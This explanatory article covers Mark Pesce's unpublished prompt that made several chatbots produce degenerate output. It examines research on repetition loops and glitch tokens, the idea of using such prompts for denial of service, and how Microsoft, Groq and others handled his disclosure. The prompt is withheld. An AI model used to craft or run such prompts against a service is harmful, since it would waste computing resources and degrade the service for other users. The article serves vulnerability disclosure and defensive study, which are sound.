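# Mark Pesce's chatbot-breaking prompt and how AI companies responded

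## What did Mark Pesce find?

In May 2024 the American-Australian technologist Mark Pesce reported that one ordinary request made almost every AI chatbot he tried produce incoherent output. Writing in The Register, a technology news site that carries his column, he called the request "LLM Kryptonite", after the mineral that disables Superman. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of program that produces a chatbot's answers.) He had tried to tell the companies but found hardly anyone who would deal with the problem, and he concluded that the industry does not care whether its products are broken.

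Almost everything on record about the failure comes from Pesce. This account relies on Heavybit's *Ep. #17, How We Gather Our Thoughts with Mark Pesce*, an episode of the podcast *Generationship* in which he told the story to the host, Rachel Chalmers. They recorded it in May 2024, as Microsoft's Build conference opened and just before the column appeared, and Pesce said he had not yet told the story in public. On 30 May he told it again on New Zealand radio. The programme summary, RNZ's *Tech* (2024), agrees with the interview on the main points, that he had found a flaw in "a number of AI systems" and had trouble alerting the companies. Because both accounts come from Pesce, the second does not independently confirm the first, and his background matters in judging them.

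Pesce is best known as the co-inventor of VRML, a mid-1990s file format that put three-dimensional scenes on web pages. He has programmed for about 45 years, some 20 of them in Python, the language he was using when he hit the failure. He also co-founded Wisely AI, a consultancy that advises organisations on using AI safely. In *Always Imperfect*, a podcast series about what the firm learned from its clients, he calls himself "the other co-founder" beside Drew Smith. ADAPT's *Wisely AI*, a supplier listing from an Australian research firm, also names both men as co-founders and describes their services, which include executive coaching and staff training. Pesce's website offers a talk called "De-Risking AI", which is also the title of a Wisely AI white paper he mentioned in the interview. He therefore earns money from the subject, and a story about chatbots that break without warning is good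 publicity for someone who sells advice on using them safely. But his clients also want AI to work, and he told Chalmers that the tools are useful even if they never become perfect.

### How a chatbot writes

A large language model (model) is a program trained on a huge amount of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model to respond to. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets by far the highest. The software picks one token, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

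The same prompt can produce different answers on different tries because of the randomness. Once a bad token is in the text, the model uses it, along with the rest of the text, to predict everything after it.

The chatbots Pesce tested use a neural network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and first used for translation. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations whose numerical settings are learned in training. A transformer computes each new token from these settings and the preceding tokens, which it weighs through a mechanism called attention. It has no library of documents to search, so Pesce's description of transformers as very sophisticated search engines is loose. Pesce is a programmer and not a specialist in neural networks, so there is reason to trust his report of what appeared on his screen more than his view of the cause.

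A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, is a product built around a model. It lets users talk to the model in a conversation window, and it usually adds instructions that users never see. Programmers can instead send prompts to a model directly from their own software through an API (application programming interface), generally for a fee that depends on the number of tokens.

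Computer security also distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities. A bug is any behaviour of a program that its makers did not intend, such as a calculator rounding wrongly. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the security of a system or its users, such as a login page accepting an empty password. The categories can overlap. A crash that affects one user is just a bug, but most security teams would treat it as a vulnerability if any stranger could trigger it at will and take the service down for everybody.

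### The discovery

Pesce was writing a Python program for an intellectual property lawyer that used AI to help with copyright questions. He was also using AI to write the program. Through a paid ChatGPT account, he would describe a function to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and then inspect the code it returned. He had learned from this work that a vague request produced a bad function, so he was in the habit of thinking his prompts through. This matters because a careless prompt is the easiest explanation for a strange answer.

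The program was going to send prompts to several companies' models. Pesce wanted to test one of these prompts before building it in, and he pasted it into Copilot to save on API charges. He said Copilot went "bananas". He assumed Microsoft was having problems that day and tried again, with the same result. When Chalmers asked what "bananas" meant, Pesce answered that the output was "disintegrating". He insisted that there was nothing odd about the prompt.

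He had other chatbots open in his browser, so he tried the prompt on Mistral, made by the French company of the same name, and saw the same behaviour. Over a couple of days he tested the rest. He says he reproduced the failure in every model except Anthropic's Claude.

"Every model" means every model he tried, and the interview contains no full list. These are the systems that can be pieced together from it:

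- Copilot failed at least twice.
- Mistral failed in the same way.
- GPT-4 failed as well. He says that he knocked it out by accident while testing. Copilot ran on GPT-4 too, so these two failures are not fully independent.
- A company worth several trillion dollars, which he did not name, had a model on which he says he reproduced the flaw.
- A startup worth around a billion dollars, also unnamed, was on the list of companies he tried to warn. That implies its model failed, though he doesn't quite say so.
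- Groq, which runs other developers' models, told him that it had found the problem across all of them.
- Claude did not fail.

This spread is hard to explain by one company's outage, which was Pesce's first guess, because the products come from rival firms with separate computers and engineers. He then drew the much broader conclusion that the flaw lies in the transformer itself, but the list alone isn't enough to establish that.

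### What kind of failure it was

The only description of the output in the interview is "disintegrating". The most natural reading is that the text collapsed into repetition or nonsense, and readers of the column took it that way. In a thread on the programmers' forum Code Project, which Stachelski started under the title *An interesting article on the state of LLMs (and reporting bugs)*, one member summed up the problem as a reproducible bug that makes models "babble incessantly". That member had read the column but had not seen the output, though the description fits what Pesce told Chalmers.

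Pesce reports that a tool stopped working on a normal task, in a way that anyone looking at the screen would notice at once. Such degenerate output differs from the failures that people more often worry about in chatbots. A hallucination is a false statement that can fool a reader because it is fluent. (Pesce and Chalmers discussed hallucinations separately.) A reader might act on harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but is unlikely to act on a page of gibberish. Pesce does not describe any harmful content or the release of anyone's private data.

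The same failure would be less obvious inside a program than to a person reading the output. Pesce meant this prompt for software that would send it to a model and use whatever came back. Without a check for gibberish, that software could store it, pass it on to the next step, or run up charges for thousands of useless tokens. He caught the failure early only because he tested the prompt by hand to save a little money.

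Another forum member took the column to mean only that a model will babble if told to. The result would be unsurprising if, say, the prompt had told the model to repeat something endlessly. Pesce's description counts against this. He calls it a normal prompt, written for a legal client's software, and with 45 years of programming experience he would presumably have noticed if he had asked for nonsense. Still, the objection is fair, and he could easily have answered it by showing the prompt.

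### What is missing

Pesce has not shown the prompt's exact wording, which is the largest gap in the record. The interview also does not give how many times he ran it on each system, the model versions and settings, or a transcript of any failed answer.

The number of trials matters most for Claude. Since models choose tokens with some randomness, a fault can appear on one try and not on the next. If Claude, too, broke down on half of all attempts, a single test would miss the fault half the time, and four tests in a row would still miss it about 6% of the time. Claude's exception could therefore be luck if Pesce ran the prompt once, but twenty runs without a breakdown would mean that Claude really was different, which would be a useful clue to the cause. The count matters less for the systems that failed, because one collapse on an ordinary prompt shows that a collapse is possible. Copilot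 collapsed at least twice, but that doesn't show whether the prompt failed always or only sometimes.

Companies often replace their models, sometimes without changing the name, so it matters which versions Pesce tested. He gives no dates for his tests, but he says that he spent most of a week trying to reach the companies and that one took a week to reply, so he must have run the tests by about mid-May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new version of GPT-4, on 13 May. Anthropic was then offering Claude 3 in three sizes, and Pesce does not say which of them passed.

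The settings include the amount of randomness, the maximum length of an answer and the hidden instructions that each chatbot adds to the user's prompt. Someone typing into a chat window normally sees none of these. Pesce ran his first tests in such windows, so he was testing chatbots, each of which combines a model with whatever its company has added. He also does not say whether he tried rewording the prompt. If changing one phrase had stopped the failure, that would have shown which part of the text was responsible.

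### Why he kept the prompt secret

Pesce told Chalmers that he was deliberately "dancing around all of the specifics". He believed he had a weapon, a very simple prompt that could "DDOS" GPT-4, and he called it a "flaming bag of kryptonite". A denial-of-service attack makes a system slow or unavailable by using up its resources, and a distributed one (DDoS) does this from many machines at once. Pesce was one person using a browser, so "denial of service" fits his case better. He feared that if one person could do this by accident, a crowd with the same prompt could do it deliberately.

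The danger is plausible, but the interview does not establish it. A model that babbles until it reaches its length limit uses more computing power than one that gives a short answer, and thousands of people sending such a prompt would multiply the load. But Pesce does not say how GPT-4 stopped working when he tried it. Perhaps only his own session froze, which would be a nuisance but much less serious than an outage. He gives no measurement of the load and no evidence that other users noticed anything.

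Pesce followed the usual practice in computer security, where a person who finds a dangerous flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the details. A friend in Sydney had told him that he had to go through the proper reporting process. This is sound advice for a vulnerability, but there is little reason to keep an ordinary bug secret, because publishing the prompt would have let hundreds of programmers rerun it within hours, vary the wording and compare models. Pesce could not be sure which of the two he had found, and chose the cautious course. The prompt appears never to have become public, so the only other people who could repeat his test were those at the companies who received his reports.

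## What could make many chatbots fail on the same prompt?

Pesce attributed the failures to a flaw in the transformer, the neural network design behind every chatbot that failed. But those chatbots probably also had similar training text and similar rules for picking tokens. Choosing between these explanations requires examining how a reply breaks down.

### How a reply ends, or fails to end

The software builds a reply one token at a time until it picks the end token or reaches the length limit. The company sets the rule for picking each token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random instead. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a cut-off excludes the unlikely ones.

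This basic procedure doesn't check whether the reply makes sense. Suppose, for illustration, that the end token has a constant 1 in 200 chance at each step. The average reply is then 200 tokens long. If something in the text cuts that chance to 1 in 20,000, the average without a limit would be 20,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000, about 82% of replies would reach it, compared with about two in a billion at the original chance. In a real model, the chance varies from tiny in the middle of a sentence to much higher after a natural closing line, so a text that never reaches a closing line may never stop by itself.

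A language model can get stuck in a loop because repeated text makes further repetition more likely. If a sentence already appears three times in a text, a fourth copy is a reasonable prediction. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). For the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly generated ones, each repetition made the next more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the probability also rose almost steadily in loops that a model had produced itself.

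*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why a loop is so hard to leave. The chance that a loop repeats once more is the product of the chances that each of its tokens comes up again. Suppose a phrase has ten tokens and each has a 90% chance of following the loop. Another full copy has a 35% chance, and three in a row have only a 4% chance. If repetition raises each token's chance to 99.9%, another copy has a 99% chance and a hundred in a row have a 37% chance.

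The cut-off can prevent a loop from ending. A common version keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only candidate left. If that holds for every token in the phrase, the loop cannot end before the length limit. Chen and Wang fed repeated phrases to eleven small open models, which anyone can download, and found that between 71% and 100% of the phrases locked in this way with this cut-off, depending on the model, while none did without a cut-off.

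The researchers had planted those loops themselves, so they also let models write freely under the developers' recommended settings. When asked for prose, one model looped in 0% of replies and another in 7%. When asked for structured output, such as tables or data files, they looped in 21% and 16%. Pesce wrote his prompt for use inside a program, and such prompts often request structured output because it is easier for programs to process. He doesn't say whether his did. If it did, the prompt could have been prone to causing loops even though it was ordinary. But GPT-4 was far larger than the models tested, so these results may not apply to it.

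### What sets off the breakdown

*DharmaOCR* (2026) notes in its review of the research that degenerate output has no single root cause. The earliest suspected cause is the rule for picking tokens. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, 73.66% of the continuations repeated themselves, compared with 0.28% of the human texts. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, those that together made up 95% of the probability, reduced the figure to 0.36%. Sampling from the whole vocabulary also avoided loops, but the text became incoherent and included an invented word, "umidauda". Pesce's "disintegrating" could describe either the loops produced by too little randomness or the gibberish produced by too much.

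Training also matters. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. When they made models ignore some of the repeated words during training, the models looped much less, which is better evidence that repetition in the data causes looping than the correlation alone.

A model can also loop because it learned imperfectly from good data. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Under greedy decoding, a small model looped in 30% of its replies, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped no more than the larger model, so the researchers named errors in learning as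 a key cause. The small model also looped more on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest. So a prompt can look normal to a person and still be hard for a model, which may then repeat an easy step because it has not learned the next one.

Other breakdowns depend on strange input. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often stray into unrelated text when a prompt repeats one word many times. The first token of a text normally attracts an unusual share of a transformer's attention, which seems to help the model write fluently. An early layer marks that token, and a few neurons amplify the mark. The layer processes a long run of identical tokens as if each were the first, so it marks the whole run and disrupts later processing. The effect took about 450 repeats in Meta's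 first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3.

This weakness involves the transformer design, so it is the best support for Pesce's idea. But a normal prompt about copyright is unlikely to contain the same word 450 times.

A single unusual token in a prompt might be enough to make a chatbot fail. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searched for tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but hardly occurred in its training. The researchers tested suspected tokens in models from Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI by placing the tokens in a routine request to reformat Python code. Pesce's prompt could have contained such a token without his noticing. But companies use different vocabularies, so one token is unlikely to have made all of their models fail.

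### Faults in the computers that run a model

Three months before Pesce's column, ChatGPT wrote gibberish because of a fault outside its training. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the 20 February incident to an update that introduced a bug in the step where the model picks tokens. On certain arrangements of graphics chips, the programs that do the model's calculations gave wrong results, and the software picked slightly wrong tokens. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of opening its investigation and declared ChatGPT normal about seven and a half hours later.

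Claude had similar trouble in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped (InfoQ, 2025). One fault, a misconfiguration of some of Anthropic's servers, corrupted the output of several Claude models, one of them for up to nine days. The faults caused different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

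Faults like these show that gibberish doesn't always mean the model is flawed. But they fit Pesce's case poorly. He saw the failure at rival companies over a couple of days, always with the same prompt, and OpenAI's report doesn't link its bug to a particular prompt. Groq also confirmed his finding, and it runs models on chips of its own design, so a bug in graphics-chip software would not have affected it.

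### Is the transformer to blame?

In the Heavybit interview, Pesce reasoned that because every model but one failed, the problem could not be a particular vendor's and so had to be in the transformer. He was right to rule out a single vendor, but to conclude that the problem was in the transformer, he had to assume the vendors shared nothing else.

Claude is also a transformer but did not fail, so the transformer design alone is not enough to cause the failure. Pesce could answer that Claude had the same weakness but that it took more to trigger, just as Llama 3 needed nearly nine times as many repeats as the first Llama. Anthropic might also have added a safeguard that stopped the output. Either is possible, but in both cases something besides the design determines which models fail.

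Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) examined 17 models, including two transformer families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, that the same laboratory had trained on the same collection of text. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly added the most probable next token based on only the latest two, and counted how many runs ended with one token repeating forever. The figure was 43% for a Pythia model and 5% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the difference between the families persisted across a wide range of sizes. So neither the design nor the training text determined the outcome. A model that reads only two tokens is very different from a chatbot answering a prompt, and Vera Zúñiga warns that even nine tokens of context can change the result.

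*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which researchers asked several models to correct computer readings of 2,465 images of handwriting. Two open Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell into loops in 3.37% and 1.42% of their outputs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models differed in strength and in how the researchers ran them, so the result does not explain why only some looped, but it shows that the same task can cause loops in some models and not in others.

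The failures in Pesce's test also overlap, because Copilot and GPT-4 shared a model and the models Groq runs may have included some he had already tried.

Similar training could account for the rest. Companies train on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same errors. No seahorse emoji has ever existed, but in 2025 a simple question about whether there is one confused GPT-5, and Claude did little better, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*. The blogger Theia Vogel, whom duncan.dev quotes, suggested that the models' mistake may come from the many people in the training data who believe the emoji exists. She also suggested that a model could make the same wrong guess on its own, because so many other sea creatures have an emoji. Neither explanation requires a defect in the transformer.

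The prompt might also have helped cause the failure. The forum reader objected that a model told to babble will babble, while Pesce called his prompt normal, and both could be partly right. A request for every relevant example, with no number given, looks normal to a programmer but gives the model no obvious place to stop. Another reader in the thread that Stachelski started thought the fault could lie in any of a chatbot's components, or in several at once. That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the transformer alone.

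Anyone with the prompt could narrow down the cause by running it on an open model and changing only the temperature or the cut-off, which would show whether the rule for picking tokens mattered. They could also run it on a model that is not a transformer. If that model failed too, the transformer architecture could not be the whole explanation.

### A public test of 14 models

A more recent claim about a chatbot-breaking prompt was easier to check because the prompt was public. In July 2026 an Anthropic researcher posted a counterexample that Claude had found to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for more than 80 years. Users soon joked that the result drove chatbots mad, because a model trained before the discovery could verify the calculation but had learned that the problem was unsolved.

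One blogger sent the counterexample to 14 models from different companies, with default settings and no web search. Seven confirmed it and five wrongly rejected it. Claude Opus 4.8 answered that the counterexample was probably already known and asked for more information. MiniMax M3 ran past its length limit and returned nothing. In a second version of the prompt, the blogger claimed a cat had typed the formula by walking on the keyboard. MiniMax M3 answered this version, but Grok 4.5 briefly looped in its written reasoning.

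Only two of the 28 attempts looked anything like Pesce's failure, and they came from different models on different versions of the prompt. This cannot show that Pesce was wrong, because the models were two years newer than his and the prompt was different. But it is a reason to distrust a prompt's reputation until someone has tried it on many models, more than once on each.

### Could the prompt "DDOS GPT-4"?

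One endless reply could not take down a large service. With the 4,000-token limit from the earlier example, the longest reply would be 20 times the length of an ordinary 200-token reply. At an illustrative price of $30 per million tokens, it would cost 12 cents instead of 0.6 cents. A request for a long story could use just as many tokens, and a service with millions of users handles such requests all the time. A frozen session or a usage limit is therefore a more likely explanation for what Pesce saw than an outage.

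A script that sends the prompt 10,000 times could require 40 million tokens, as many as 200,000 ordinary replies. That might slow a small service with few spare computers. A large company would probably notice the traffic, and limits on how many requests each account can make would force an attacker to use many accounts. Because each request would use as many tokens as 20 ordinary ones, an attacker would need fewer requests, but still a great many.

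The general danger is real, and researchers study it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to make models waste computing power. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites earlier work in which specially built prompts reliably drove models into sustained repetition under controlled conditions. This supports Pesce's belief that a prompt can do this, but the researchers were looking for such prompts, while he says he found his by chance.

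Customers who pay by the token may be the most exposed. In Chen and Wang's tests of structured output, loops made up 12.4% of one model's output tokens and 16.3% of another's, with no attacker involved. A program that responds to gibberish by resending the same prompt would increase the bill.

Developers can also break loops while the model is writing. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows each time the same continuation recurs. On those two models, the number of replies that looped to the limit fell from 59 and 54 out of 360 to zero. But repetition is often appropriate, and such penalties can suppress it too. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that the internal features that drive endless repetition in Qwen models are also active when a model repeats a user's question or copies the options in a multiple-choice test. When users asked for exact repetition, Chen and Wang's modified sampler cut the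 success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

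## How did the companies respond to his report?

Only the companies could examine and repair their own chatbots, so Pesce spent most of a week in May 2024 looking for someone who would. He described his dealings with five companies in the interview with Heavybit. None appears to have published its own account, so every answer in this table comes from him.

| Company | How he reached it | Time to a reply | Answer |
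|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Personal contacts, then the form for reporting vulnerabilities | One day | A bug, but not a vulnerability |
| Groq | Contact page | One day | Same fault on all the models it runs; would pass the report on |
| Mistral | Contact page, twice | No reply | None |
| Unnamed startup worth about $1 billion | PR agency | No reply | None |
| Unnamed company worth several trillion dollars | A contact at vice-president level | One week | AI team too busy |

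Mistral and the startup had not replied by the time of the interview. Pesce seems to have run his tests that same month, so they may have had only a week or two to answer, which is short by the industry's standards. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting rules of 264 companies and found that the published response times included "within 90 days".

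On the other hand, Pesce had better access than most people. He knew staff at Microsoft and a senior manager at the unnamed giant. A customer without such contacts would have had only the forms and contact pages.

### Groq, Mistral and the unnamed companies

Groq gave Pesce the most useful reply. He sent a message and his documentation through its contact page, and the next day staff told him he was right. Their confirmation is the closest thing on record to a second test of the prompt. Pesce was relieved, because it meant he wasn't "just making this up".

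Groq couldn't retrain the models because it hadn't made them, but it promised to forward the report to the developers. Pesce doesn't say which developers received it or whether any of them answered. Groq did control the software that ran the models, so if the fault was a repetition loop, Groq could have tried a penalty on repeated text without waiting for the developers.

Mistral also had a contact page, but it never answered the two messages Pesce sent there. Anyone who could judge a technical report may never have seen them. The startup published contact details only for its PR agency. Pesce found the agency helpful, and it eventually got his report to the startup's chief technology officer, who never replied. The startup's silence is harder to excuse than Mistral's, because the report had reached someone who would understand it.

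Pesce's contact at the multi-trillion-dollar company offered to find people in its AI unit. A week later, the contact told him the team was too busy "putting the fires out" from a model it had just released. Pesce heard this secondhand, so the quoted words may not be the team's own. It is also unclear whether anyone in the AI unit looked at the prompt before declining. Putting those problems first was reasonable if they were serious faults affecting many customers, but the company apparently offered no later date and no other person to deal with the report.

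### Why Microsoft called it a bug

Pesce's contacts at Microsoft told him to file a vulnerability report. He did, and a day later a security team replied that it considered the problem a bug, not a security vulnerability. Pesce doubted that the team understood what a prompt attack was.

Microsoft had published rules on this subject nine months earlier, in August 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains what the company would treat as a vulnerability in an AI product, and it discusses attacks through prompts at length. The ability to insert text into a prompt counted only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it carry out a completely different task.

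Pesce's case fits poorly under input perturbation, a category in those rules that sounds similar. The category covers changes to a valid input that make a model give wrong output, such as altering a few dots in a photograph so that a program misidentifies what it shows. Microsoft required the change to cause errors consistently and demonstrably affect security, and it specifically ruled out merely finding an example of incorrect output. Pesce had written a prompt that failed as it stood, rather than altering an input that worked, and he had not shown that the failure endangered anyone's security.

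Microsoft also excluded manipulated responses that only the attacker could see. This fits Pesce's case, since the output broke down in his own browser. The word "attacker" doesn't suit a customer whose tool has broken, but the exclusion makes sense for a security team, because someone who can spoil only his own answers is no threat to other users.

Pesce instead feared that a crowd could use the prompt to slow Copilot down for everybody. That would count as denial of service, a category in which Microsoft already included flaws that make a model respond slowly. The team would have needed some evidence of an effect on other users to put his report in that category. Pesce doesn't say whether he told Microsoft that he had accidentally knocked out GPT-4.

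Microsoft's severity rules for online services perhaps left some room for argument. Under them, the company may fix some denial-of-service flaws "that require low attacker resources" after reviewing each case. A short prompt that anybody can paste into a free chatbot requires very few resources. The same rules rate a flaw as low in severity if it only forces a user to refresh the page, and rate one example that takes down a server as moderate. So the decision would again have depended on whether the prompt froze one session or a whole service. However, this wording comes from the version in force in November 2026, and the 2024 version may have differed.

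On the evidence Pesce describes, Microsoft's answer was correct under its own rules, but its follow-up was lacking. His contacts had sent him to a form for reporting vulnerabilities, and the team behind the form had told him that his problem wasn't one. The August 2023 rules directed people with out-of-scope problems to the product's feedback channel, as for "other non-security bugs". Pesce doesn't say that the security team told him this, or that it forwarded his report to the people who built Copilot.

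The speed of the reply also raises the question of whether Microsoft tested the prompt first. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), released that July, Microsoft research manager Andrew Paverd explained that his colleagues first try to reproduce a reported problem, asking the sender for more information if they need it. They then assess its severity with the product's engineers, who start on a fix at the same time. A day may be enough to test a prompt in Copilot, but Pesce doesn't say whether the team did so. The team did call the problem a bug, which suggests that it at least believed him.

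### The missing menu entry

Pesce also noted that Copilot was missing from the form's drop-down menu of products. He took this as a sign that Microsoft wasn't thinking about attacks on its chatbot.

A name change is a more likely explanation. Copilot was previously called Bing Chat, after Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft (2023) listed Bing Chat among the products covered by the AI bug bounty it started in October 2023, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Offers Up to $15,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* told researchers to file their reports in the Bing section of the company's portal. According to the revision history in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the company renamed the covered product Copilot on 11 April 2024, about a month before Pesce's report. If nobody had updated the menu, the correct choice in May was still "Bing".

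So the form probably did cover Copilot, but under a name that an outsider had little reason to choose. That is a lesser failing than Pesce alleged, though it could easily have discouraged someone less persistent. The menu now has an entry for "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs".

Pesce probably would not have received the bounty anyway, and he doesn't say that he wanted money. His prompt certainly modified Copilot's behaviour, and SecurityWeek's summary listed bugs that "influence or modify Bing's chat behavior" among those Microsoft would accept. But rewards, which started at $2,000, were only for vulnerabilities of critical or important severity. Microsoft's current bounty rules also exclude denial-of-service attacks, though that exclusion may not have applied to Pesce, because the company revised its list several times in 2025.

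Paverd's comments on the podcast suggest how the staff thought about such cases. He said that a prompt that let someone harm other users needed immediate attention, but that for one that made the AI "behave slightly differently" he would first ask whether it met the standard for the bounty. The gibberish Pesce's prompt produced is more than a slight difference, but the test Paverd described was the effect on other people. He also said that Microsoft was concentrating on security problems for the time being and planned to think more broadly later. Yet the host, Sherrod DeGrippo, had opened the discussion by remarking that people now find AI bugs by accident while using the products, and Pesce had found his that way.

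### OpenAI's rule on what a model writes

OpenAI is absent from Pesce's list of contacts, which is surprising given his fears for GPT-4. In the interview he describes no attempt to tell the company. (Microsoft's current bounty rules direct people who find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.)

OpenAI had been running a bug bounty since April 2023. It invited the public to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and offered between $200 and $20,000 for each (OpenAI, 2023). The detailed rules, on the website of its partner Bugcrowd, were much narrower than this announcement. According to TechTarget, they made problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" for rewards unless they also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. Someone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have thought that the bounty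 covered a prompt that broke ChatGPT.

A page of gibberish is a problem with the content of a response. Under this rule, Pesce would have needed to show that his prompt did something more, such as slowing ChatGPT for other people. A warning about what a crowd might do would probably not have been enough, because the rule uses the word "verifiable". OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs". This is true of a general tendency to give biased answers, but it is less convincing for one prompt that reliably makes a chatbot produce gibberish. Such a prompt looks very much like an individual bug, even if its cause lies somewhere in billions of numerical settings. OpenAI later opened a separate bounty for safety problems, but it requires a direct path to user harm.

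Companies were still working out their bounty rules for AI when Pesce reported his prompt. The earliest change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies revised their rules on AI in 2023, and four formally excluded certain problems that year, including off-topic chatbot answers. At least twenty made changes in 2024, and thirteen of those explicitly added AI vulnerabilities to what they would accept. Microsoft revised its rules more often than any other company in the study.

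Few companies addressed the danger that worried Pesce. Even in the policies Piao and colleagues collected in 2025, only two mentions of AI flaws concerned the use of computing resources, and one of them excluded such flaws.

Pesce told Chalmers that there was "no reporting process, full stop". His own account contradicts this, because he used Microsoft's process and had an answer in a day. But the formal processes at Microsoft and OpenAI were for security flaws, and he could not show that the fault he had found was a security flaw. He found nobody at either company whose job was to take a report of an ordinary malfunction, however dramatic, and tell him what became of it.

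### The sequel in July 2024

Publicity brought Pesce more attention than his reports had. In July he wrote a second column, which the security news aggregator Vumetric excerpts under the headline *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024). He had received many times more email from readers than in the previous ten years combined. He complained that too many of these readers just wanted the prompt so they could "lay waste" to language models. This supports his decision to keep the prompt secret, because some people would have tried to misuse it, though it doesn't show that they would have succeeded.

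In one message, a well-known figure in computer networking who now worked at a large technology company asked for the prompt and promised to give it to the right group there. Pesce withheld the person's name, and the excerpt does not identify the company or include Pesce's reply. It also omits the response described as dire in the headline.

In the excerpt, Pesce adds that some models would "regularly" crash with the prompt. This suggests that he had run it many times and that the original failure was not a fluke, but he still gives no counts.

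He also reports that in ChatGPT and Copilot, "something looks like it has been patched" so that the prompt no longer had its effect. A deliberate repair is plausible, because Microsoft had held his documentation since May and the first column gave both companies a public reason to investigate. But Pesce is right to word this cautiously, since he could see only that the chatbots behaved differently.

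The apparent fixes could have had causes other than Pesce's report. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May, and a new model can handle an old prompt differently even if nobody at the company has heard of it. OpenAI might also have added a general check for runaway replies. Because Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, a single change at OpenAI could have altered both products, so the two apparent fixes can't be counted as separate evidence that companies had listened to him.

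Someone with the prompt could have narrowed this down, because OpenAI kept some older versions of GPT-4 available to programmers. If an old version still collapsed and a new one did not, with both on the same settings, the change of model would probably explain the improvement. But this test would not show why OpenAI's engineers had made the change, or whether any of them had read Pesce's report.

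## Does the episode show that AI companies neglect safety?

Pesce's complaint went beyond a single prompt. In the Heavybit interview he said of the AI companies that "they just don't care if things are broken". His argument has four steps, though he leaves the second unspoken:

1. A simple prompt broke almost every chatbot he tried.
2. A responsible company needs a way to hear about such faults from outsiders.
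3. The companies had "no reporting process, full stop".
4. Therefore they don't care whether their products are broken.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Groq's confirmation is good reason to believe that the prompt broke several products. But one failure is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a careful company could have released these products. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Only a tiny share of those would make sense, but that is still far more than anyone could test.

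The same arithmetic supports the second step. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways the developers never considered. A company can monitor its own servers for trouble, for example by counting replies that reach the length limit. But one customer's rare prompt would hardly change that count, so somebody has to report it.

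The replies from Microsoft and Groq show that "no reporting process, full stop" is too strong, but Pesce did run into real gaps. In August 2024, Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) reported that technology companies had no standard way to accept outsiders' findings about flaws in AI products. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that none had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

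Figures that Piao and colleagues collected in 2025 suggest that the problem was more the rules about what could be reported than a lack of reporting channels. Of the AI companies they studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 8% of model providers lacked one. Yet only about half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or listed AI products as covered. The study has no category for nonsense output. The closest is hallucination, which the policies mentioned seven times and excluded six times.

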